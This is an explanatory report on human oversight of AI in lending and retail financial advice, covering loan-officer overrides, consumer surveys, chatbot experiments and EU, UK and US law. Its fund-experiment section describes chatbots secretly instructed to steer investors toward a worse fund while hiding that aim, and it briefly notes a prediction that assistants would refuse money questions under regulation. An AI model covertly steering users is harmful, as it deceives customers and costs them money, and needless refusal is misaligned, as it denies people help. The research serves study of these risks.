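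The lenders' systems show a green light for approval, a red one for refusal and a yellow one for cases they can't settle. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other facts and decide largely independently of the system. These systems follow rules set by management and use no machine learning, although some employees called them AI. An officer who mistakes the system for AI may expect it to detect patterns that nobody programmed it to find.

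Some borrowers need an override because the form can't record their circumstances. One adviser recalled a man who had accepted a severance payment and would receive his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system recorded that he had no income. The couple with £20,000 could have the same problem if a lender asked only for this month's salary, since one of them may soon stop work and later return at a different wage.

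The interviews also show that private information can mislead. An adviser described colleagues who rejected a sound business because another company in the same industry had once defaulted. A researcher had heard a lender say that a bad gut feeling could be enough to refuse an applicant whose figures looked good. These employees would probably say they knew something the system did not, so a bank needs to check such beliefs against repayments.

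Officers also need permission to depart from the recommendation. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) with companies that sell to business customers on credit. All the companies saw a machine's recommendations, but half had more freedom to depart from them. On average, the companies with more freedom reduced their credit risk more, especially with customers that were private companies without social media accounts. The machine may have had the least information about those customers. Trade credit is short-term and carries no explicit interest, so the result may not apply to a five-year loan.

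Formal permission to override a recommendation may not be enough. Züger and colleagues point out that employees may hesitate to use it if they fear serious consequences for a mistake. If a bank blames loan officers for defaults when they overrode the model but never when they followed it, their safest choice is to follow every recommendation, even when they have good evidence against it. Judging overrides by the information available at the time would reduce this problem.

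Giving an officer time is worthwhile when they could learn something that changes the decision. At a 20% risk, the earlier question about job contracts was worth £144 per applicant, which would easily pay for a half-hour meeting.

Of the four conditions, information has the most support in these studies. It helped in the loan-evaluation experiment and was associated with higher profit in Zhejiang, while the German bankers, who had no extra facts, did not measurably improve accuracy. Incentives have the next most support, though rewarding repayment can discourage officers from looking for bias. There is little direct evidence on time, since the effects of busy hours and late afternoons mostly disappeared under closer analysis. Without authority, officers can't use the other three to change a decision, but authority also lets them act on a hometown tie or a sales target. A bank should therefore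 give the most freedom to officers who have new facts about the borrower and no personal stake in the approval.

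## Evidence from retail customers taking AI advice

Customers of the German savings bank received advice on each loan through the bank. Many households now ask an AI system directly, with no banker to check the answers.

A survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers for the Mills review found that about 26% trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. One in five adults was open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Figures on actual use vary widely. The table shows results from surveys cited in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) and *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026).

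| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 US consumers | Using AI for financial advice or information | 51% |
| US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year | Using an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude for it | 18% |
| 836 UK retail investors | Having used AI for information about investments | 54% |
| The same UK investors | That they would use AI when deciding where to invest | 43% |

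The two American figures probably differ because "information" is a broad term. Someone who once asked a chatbot what an index fund is would count towards the 51% but might not think of it as seeking guidance. In the second survey, 73% had researched online, 35% had asked family and 32% had consulted a professional. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports a survey in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, compared with 10% a year earlier. A fivefold rise in one year may partly reflect a change in the question or the sample.

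"AI" can also mean different things in these figures. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, but it chooses from predefined responses and isn't a language model.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a personal finance feature with read-only access to users' accounts. An assistant with this access could see the couple's card balance without asking them for it, but the couple would still have to make the payment themselves.

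### A fund that is worse in every market

It is usually hard to prove that advice harmed a customer. If an assistant persuades the couple to choose the equity fund over the mortgage, they may lose money, but the choice could still have been reasonable for people who can accept an 18% chance of a loss. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which always paid less after fees. Anyone who chose that fund made a mistake, whatever the market did and however they felt about risk.

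Participants received 100 tokens in each of six periods, with each token worth a quarter of a penny. They first decided how many to invest each time, from 15 to 100, and the rest went into savings. Only then did they see the fees. Fund A charged 2 tokens on every purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 tokens and 3%. If x is the amount invested each time, the final values are

A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G and B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G,

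where G is the growth of the index over the six periods. Because G is the same for both funds, it has no effect on which is better. Someone who invests 45 tokens does better with A (39.1 × G compared with 37.8 × G), and someone who invests 100 does better with B (91.2 × G compared with 89.2 × G). The two are equal at 66.7 tokens.

Some investors chose a fund alone. Others first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to steer them subtly towards a randomly chosen fund and never to reveal this. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right for 99% of 1,000 investment amounts, so the chatbot's bad advice came from its instructions.

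The researchers presented the chatbot to one other group of investors as the bank's, and told them that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Another group talked to a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the adviser had to promote.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted the worse one |
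|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person with no professional background in advice | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points when it had to promote the better fund and cut it by about 29 when it had to promote the worse one, even though investors most often sent only one message and few sent more than three.

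The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than lay advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When advisers promoted the worse fund, the difference between professionals and the two chatbots combined was under 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

Human advisers and chatbots mostly used similar arguments, though the chatbots mentioned fees more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81%). Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings statistically accounted for much of the chatbots' advantage. The same model had written the chatbots' messages, which weakens this evidence, but ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. People may also have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

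Choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, so few people had much reason to check the arithmetic. The couple might be more careful with £8,000, but people in the American workplace plans chose dominated funds even for their pensions. An otherwise identical fund that charged an extra 0.5% a year would cost the couple about £630 of the £12,800 they could typically expect after ten years.

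### Disclosure and financial knowledge

The bank's chatbot influenced investors about as much as the neutral one, although the researchers had expected investors to be more sceptical of it. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, 0.8 percentage points more investors chose the better fund with the bank's version than with the neutral one. The 95% range runs from about 7 points fewer to 9 points more, so the disclosure may have helped a little, but even a 9-point improvement would have undone less than a third of the harm.

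The disclosure was vague, though. Investors knew that the bank might gain from their choice, but not which fund paid the bonus or how large it was. The bank's name may also have reassured some people while the bonus worried others. A warning that said "we earn £40 if you choose this fund" might work better, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on persuasive chatbots outside finance in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce the chatbots' influence.

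Financial literacy may not protect people from biased AI advice either. Investors who had invested more, and so did better with B, scored somewhat higher on financial literacy. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues question whether literacy alone is enough protection.

But many of these investors may have chosen correctly only because they followed a familiar rule, picking the fund with the lower management fee. That rule was wrong for people who did better with A, and only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice. They gained most from a chatbot that promoted the better fund, which raised correct choices to 74.4% in the neutral version and 85.6% in the bank's.

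Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms compare each product an assistant is about to recommend with equivalent products. If one of those dominated it, the firm would have to record a client-specific reason for recommending the worse product. Software could probably do much of this screening, since the model scored 99% on the neutral question. The screen couldn't help the couple choose between the fund and the mortgage, because neither is better in every case.

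### What customers' ratings measure

Customers who received bad advice in the fund experiment were almost as satisfied as those who received good advice. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues propose using unusually low satisfaction to trigger an audit. That could work across thousands of conversations, but one customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good.

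In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 US adults rated written advice on financial decisions such as credit card debt and emergency savings. ChatGPT wrote the original advice for each of eight scenarios. The researchers then rewrote it by hand in the style of a financial planner and of an online forum, keeping the facts, main reasoning and recommendation the same. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some a wrong one and some none. *Trustworthy FinAInce* appears to analyse the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

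The planner's style scored better than the AI's on nine of ten ratings, by 0.20 to 0.47 of the typical spread in people's answers. It did so on eight of the ten when the advice had no label. When participants compared all three versions of the advice for another scenario, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

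The experiment shows that wording alone can make people trust advice more and feel more willing to follow it. The planner's version could be written without a planner's qualifications, and a developer could train an assistant to use the same style. Because the advice was the same in substance, the experiment can't show whether people recognise bad advice.

Labels had less consistent effects. In the first paper, Kapadia and colleagues report that wrong labels reduced the planner style's lead on how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, they found no evidence that the label changed the effect of style on any outcome. They analysed the ratings differently in the two papers, so the first result needs confirmation.

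Trust can also rise without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. In the fund experiment, by contrast, satisfaction differed only slightly while good choices differed by more than 50 points. Perhaps people already know what they think about giving to charity, while few can easily tell which of two fee schedules is cheaper. A firm that measures only trust or satisfaction can't tell whether its assistant improves decisions.

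Users may get on well with an assistant that has misunderstood them. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied whether AI advisers could learn investors' preferences through conversation and how the adviser's personality affected trust. Greubel and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such advisers can recommend unsuitable investments when a client's preferences are ambiguous or conflicting. This couple's preferences conflict because they want growth, safety and the freedom to stop work.

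### Assistants that challenge a mistaken belief

Suppose the couple believe that last year's best-performing fund will also perform best next year. An assistant can correct this belief, discuss it politely or agree with it. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested how such conversations affect Americans who work full-time. Participants rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100, without knowing that the statements were misconceptions. They then worked on the one they believed most strongly.

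The first study used a version of GPT-4o that was told to correct the misconception and given reasoning from finance professors to draw on. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement that participants also discussed. The change was still present ten days later among participants who returned. On average, participants became unsure of the misconception but did not reject it.

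The second study, with 721 people, compared this chatbot with one told only to discuss the belief. Other participants wrote down their own reasons for holding the belief or did an unrelated task.

| What participants did | Change in agreement, compared with the unrelated task | Became more convinced of the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons | About the same | About 20% |
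| Discussed it with the chatbot | About the same | 27.6% |
| Talked to the correcting chatbot | 49 points lower | About as many as after the unrelated task |

Discussion without correction therefore made some people more certain of a false belief, even though the average barely changed. One reason may be that GPT-4o's own answers were inconsistent. When the researchers asked it about the same misconceptions several times, it sometimes endorsed the misconceptions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may reject them more reliably.

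Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot helps people only if it is meant to correct them, but the two chatbots differed in more than their instructions. Only the correcting one held a conversation of several turns. The researchers also excluded 24% of its users, some for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1% of the other chatbot's users. The people who remained may have been more willing to listen.

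The third study found that explanations pitched below a person's level of financial knowledge worked much less well than explanations at their level. It has a similar weakness, because the researchers kept only 44% of the people who received matching explanations, compared with 80% of those who received simpler ones.

All three studies measured people's stated beliefs, and none checked whether they later invested differently. Still, a large change in belief after one conversation is both encouraging and worrying, because the chatbot that corrected misconceptions and the one that sold the worse fund both had instructions to persuade. A customer talking to either would hear plausible arguments from a confident assistant and could not see who had set its goal.

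### Embarrassing details

An adviser can only allow for debts and habits that the client reveals. Suppose the couple have another £3,000 of debt on a store card at 24% and are too ashamed to mention it. They invest £8,000 as advised. The hidden debt costs them £720 a year in interest, while £3,000 in the fund would typically grow by about £144.

In *AI Advisors and the Competence-Judgment Tradeoff in Information Disclosure*, by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang, participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones, according to Zaino. But they were less willing to share information with a financial adviser when their trouble came from frivolous spending than when it came from a medical emergency. Eric So told MIT Sloan that embarrassed people are more likely to turn to AI for professional advice because it doesn't judge them.

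This could be an advantage of AI advice, since the details people hide are often the ones that should change a plan. But it helps only if the assistant uses those details, and Ross and Lo found that models often based an allocation on one or two client details. People may also overlook who else can read what they type. If the assistant belongs to their bank, they could be telling a lender about debts they would never mention to its staff.

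### Earlier automated advisers

Before chatbots, automated advice came mostly from robo-advisers, which use details about a customer to choose a portfolio and may also buy the investments and adjust them over time. In *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, Huang and Ouyang put robo-advisers' share of the world's professionally managed assets below 2%, despite their low cost. They attribute this to the system lacking private information about what the customer wants, which leaves the customer to work out how far a recommendation is wrong for them. A conversation could reduce that problem if it brings out the right details.

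The evidence is mixed on whether involving a human makes people more likely to follow advice. The savings-bank customers followed advice more often when a banker was involved, but Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Christoph Merkle in which people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a financial professional's. Neither result shows whether a human adviser makes the advice better.

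### The missing test

None of these studies showed households an AI system's confidence and then followed what happened to their own money. The fund experiment paid people for their choices, but the funds were virtual and the chatbots displayed no probabilities. The studies of written advice and misconceptions recorded ratings and beliefs. The life-cycle results describe what Stanford GSB calls "virtual people". The closest evidence on how a household would respond to reading "18% chance of ending below £20,000" therefore comes from the effects of displayed confidence in photograph and puzzle tasks.

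A provider with read access to customers' accounts could run a better test. It could recommend the same fund to every customer who agreed to take part, but show only half of them the chance of a loss. After a year, it could count how many in each group had sold at a loss. If showing the chance of a loss cut that share from 10% to 8%, the provider would need about 3,200 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 285 people who rated written advice, but a tiny share of the customers who use an assistant like Erica. The provider would also have to ask people why they sold, because a household that has just lost a salary may be right to sell at a loss.

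## What the law requires of the person in the loop

A bank that refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation may have to explain the refusal, offer a human review, or both, depending on where it lends. People who follow a general-purpose chatbot's advice usually have no right to an explanation or a review. Some rules require only that a person takes part in the decision, while others require that the person can exercise judgement. Few rules require anyone to check whether that judgement improves decisions.

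### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for the contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the lender must let the applicant ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

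The word "solely" gives lenders a reason to have someone click "confirm" on every recommendation. European data protection authorities rejected this practice in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without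 an explanation, because the bureau would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The court did not say how much reliance is too much. To show that its officers do more than pass on the score, a bank needs evidence of what they considered, because a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't reveal whether they examined the files.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It said that people can ask for an explanation of how a system actually used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough, but that telling them how different data would have changed the result might be.

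A weak human review can leave an applicant worse off than full automation would. If the officer does just enough to take the decision outside Article 22, the applicant loses the right under that article to ask for human intervention afterwards. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It gives applicants a right to an explanation and a human review whenever their creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the decision.

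### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires such a system to be designed so that the person overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. The design must also let that person stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output unchecked.

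Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about effective human judgement, not just having a person present. But it requires only that the system make judgement possible, so a bank might be able to comply even if no officer ever used the override button. The rule that two people must separately verify a result applies to certain biometric identification systems, not to credit.

The company that develops the system (the provider) must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the bank using it (the deployer) to implement. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseer's competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides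 how much time an officer has for each file.

That paper also finds the duty to enable awareness hard to enforce. The experiment with city photographs suggested that awareness may not help much anyway.

These oversight duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. National Law Review reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for credit assessment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As originally adopted, the Act also exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. The Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, which could include the German lenders' traffic-light systems.

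The Act's high-risk list doesn't include investment advice, so these duties would not cover an assistant that only helps the couple decide what to do with £20,000. If a regulated firm provides the advice, EU investment rules apply. The firm has to assess suitability, meaning how well a product fits a client's needs, means and tolerance of risk. Using software doesn't reduce that responsibility.

### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

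The UK has moved away from the EU's approach to automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, a lender can fully automate most decisions if it provides safeguards. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

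The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so having a person present isn't enough. It leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but when judging this, firms must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and a firm can't defend a bad outcome just by showing that someone approved it.

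In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, which create no new requirements. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how staff could challenge them or escalate a problem. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on a person to catch a model's mistakes. If people have to intervene to prevent poor outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or the way it uses the model.

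The Senior Managers Regime also makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. The FCA can act against an executive if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Executives must understand the firm's use of AI well enough to challenge it, but they don't need to know every technical detail. Professional Adviser's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* reports that CFA Institute has asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight".

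### Guidance, targeted support and advice

A UK firm's duties to the couple depend on how personal its help is. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) describes four levels, which the table applies to the couple's £8,000.

| Kind of help | What the couple might read | Whom it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Education | "An equity fund holds shares in many companies" | Anyone |
| Guidance | "You could save, invest or repay debt, and these are the risks of each" | Anyone with that choice |
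| Targeted support | "People with enough cash savings and no expensive debt could consider this fund" | A group in similar circumstances |
| Advice | "You should put £8,000 into this fund" | This couple |

Since April 2026, firms have been able to offer targeted support, in which they suggest ready-made options to groups of consumers. It is meant for people who would never pay for personal advice. Mills reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. Firms collect less information about each person for targeted support than for personal advice, so they are more likely to miss a detail such as a salary that stops in six months.

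A chatbot can go through all four levels in one conversation. It might start by explaining what a fund is and end by saying what it would do in the couple's place. If a regulated firm did this, the last answer could count as advice. Hassans points out that the law is less clear for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer isn't a financial firm and may not be giving financial advice "by way of business", which is part of the legal test.

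Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA in July 2026. Two directly concern these users. The first was to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates. Mills wanted the FCA to review, within three to six months, how far people rely on general-purpose tools and what harm might follow, but did not propose extending the perimeter immediately. The second was to develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. The other five covered system-wide oversight, more autonomous models, the FCA's AI Lab, the foundations for AI agents in finance, and the FCA's own use of AI in supervision.

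The FCA had begun work on six of the seven by October, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA declined to create the public service and said it would build on existing work to help investors spot scams and challenge unreliable AI answers.

### Using a chatbot without redress

According to the FCA, users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. A customer who receives unsuitable advice from a regulated firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. The couple could not do this if a general-purpose chatbot gave them the same advice. Only 40% of people who use AI for advice realise that they have no recourse if something goes wrong, according to a speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer,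 reported by COVER.

The FCA has responded by asking AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to make the existing boundary clearer. Mondaq notes that the FCA did not say whether this was voluntary or might become a requirement.

According to Legal 500, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the regulatory perimeter might eventually need to change, and called this a question for society and Parliament. Nine days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quoted Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, as saying that the regulator would not advocate new legislation. The two positions are compatible, but they leave the decision to Parliament while the regulator isn't asking it to act. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory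 perimeter?*, challenges the legal position itself, arguing that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

People could learn from a disclaimer that they have no redress, which would be useful, but it may not make them more careful. Disclosing the bank's interest made little difference in the fund experiment. Hassans expects that extending regulation to every general-purpose model would lead developers to make their assistants refuse questions about money, which would mostly hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

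### Reasons and client duties in the United States

US credit law requires reasons for a refusal but does not require a human decision-maker. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used, however complicated its model is, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

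The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine a score with an officer's judgement. If the score alone leads to refusal, the lender's stated reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a middle band and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both. An officer who refuses a borderline applicant because of a bad feeling therefore has to identify a factor that the bank can state in writing. A written reason makes the decision easier to challenge, although it doesn't show whether the factor predicts default.

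Investment advisers, including registered robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty to their clients. They must act in the client's best interest, not put their own interest first, and have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. Brokers who recommend securities to retail customers have a similar but separate duty under Regulation Best Interest. Neither duty requires a person to check each AI recommendation.

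In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors'. The rule could have covered a chatbot designed to promote its owner's more expensive fund. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving firms subject to their general duties. In 2024, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told its members that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

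How US law treats general-purpose assistants is less clear. The Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of giving advice on securities for compensation, but exempts genuine publishers. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied this exemption to a newsletter because its advice was impersonal. The exemption is harder to apply to an assistant that adjusts its answer to the couple's income and retraining plans, because that advice is personal.

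### Whether confidence must be accurate or visible

None of these regimes generally requires a bank to show its loan officer a calibrated probability, or an AI assistant to tell a household how confident it is, though several rules come close.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, with the measures stated in the instructions | Calibration, or a confidence figure for each case |
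| EU bank capital rules | Banks that use their own models to set capital must compare predicted and actual default rates in each risk grade | Showing the probability to the loan officer |
| US Regulation B | Lenders that use age as a predictive factor in a score must validate and periodically revalidate the scoring system | A test of whether stated probabilities match default rates |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lenders must disclose a credit score they used to refuse someone | Expressing that score as a probability |

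The bank capital rule comes closest to requiring calibration, but it is meant to ensure that the bank holds enough capital. The AI Act would allow a provider to report only how well its model ranks borrowers. That measure would not have revealed the problem with the LendingClub loans, where the ranking stayed accurate but the probabilities did not.

UK firms' communications must generally be fair, clear and not misleading, including any confidence figures they choose to show. A firm whose assistant shows 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time would probably fail that standard. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA is concerned about firms that exaggerate the accuracy or reliability of their AI. A firm could avoid the risk by removing the figure, but customers would then have to judge the advice by its tone.

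### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The policies can then do harm, because promising human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and harder to hold the agencies and companies behind it responsible.

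In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their situation.

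A loan reviewer can be in the same position. If a bank has two reviewers for 10,000 applications a month and each works 140 hours, they have about 100 seconds per application. When a bad refusal is discovered, the bank can show that a trained person approved the refusal, even though nobody could have read the bank statements and checked the reasons in that time.

Green proposes that government agencies justify using an algorithm before adopting it and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public, or its representatives, would then review and approve the decision to adopt it. Private lenders have no equivalent democratic process, but a regulator could still ask them for the same evidence before accepting human review as a safeguard.

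### Why a named decision-maker still matters

The main reply to Green is that a human decision-maker does more than improve average accuracy. An applicant can tell a person about a severance payment that the form has no space for, and that person can change the decision. Without someone who can do this, the applicant may only be able to correct the data and get the same answer again. A named person also has to give reasons and can be held responsible for them.

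This reply is strongest for reviews that applicants request, because the applicant often brings new information and the reviewer has far fewer files to read. Both conditions matter, given the evidence that officers add most when they have information the model lacks. The rights to contest a decision under EU and UK data law therefore fit the evidence better than a duty to check every output for mistakes. But these rights only help people who know about them and are willing to complain.

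A loan officer can be held responsible for ignoring a payslip, but not for a workload that allows 100 seconds per file or a model that nobody recalibrated. The Senior Managers Regime handles this better because it also assigns responsibility to someone with the power to hire more reviewers or withdraw the system. Whether it works in practice depends on whether the FCA asks that manager for more than an organisation chart.

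### Evidence of effective oversight

A firm can easily produce a policy, a training certificate and a log of approvals, but these mainly show that a person was present. To show that reviewers have real authority, the firm could record how long they spent on each file, what information they saw, and whether they needed a manager's permission to override the AI. It could also report how often overrides turned out to be right.

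A planted-error test would provide more direct evidence. Suppose a bank mixes 80 past applications into an officer's work without affecting real customers. In 40 of them, the model made a known mistake, such as counting a family loan as salary, and in the other 40 its recommendation was sound. If the officer corrects 24 of the mistakes (60%) and wrongly overrides four of the sound recommendations (10%), the officer is doing better than someone overriding at random, who would have similar rates in both groups. With only 40 planted mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% rate is roughly 45% to 75%, so the bank should combine results across officers before drawing conclusions about its process.

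A bank that reviews refusals on request also needs to check the refusals that nobody challenged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refused applicants ask for a review and the bank reverses 20 of the refusals. This shows that its reviewers have the power to change decisions, but not how many of the other 950 refusals were mistaken. The bank could review a random sample of those 950 with the same care and invite the applicants to add information. If it finds many mistakes there too, it should correct the model or process that produced them and reopen the remaining refusals, instead of waiting for more complaints.
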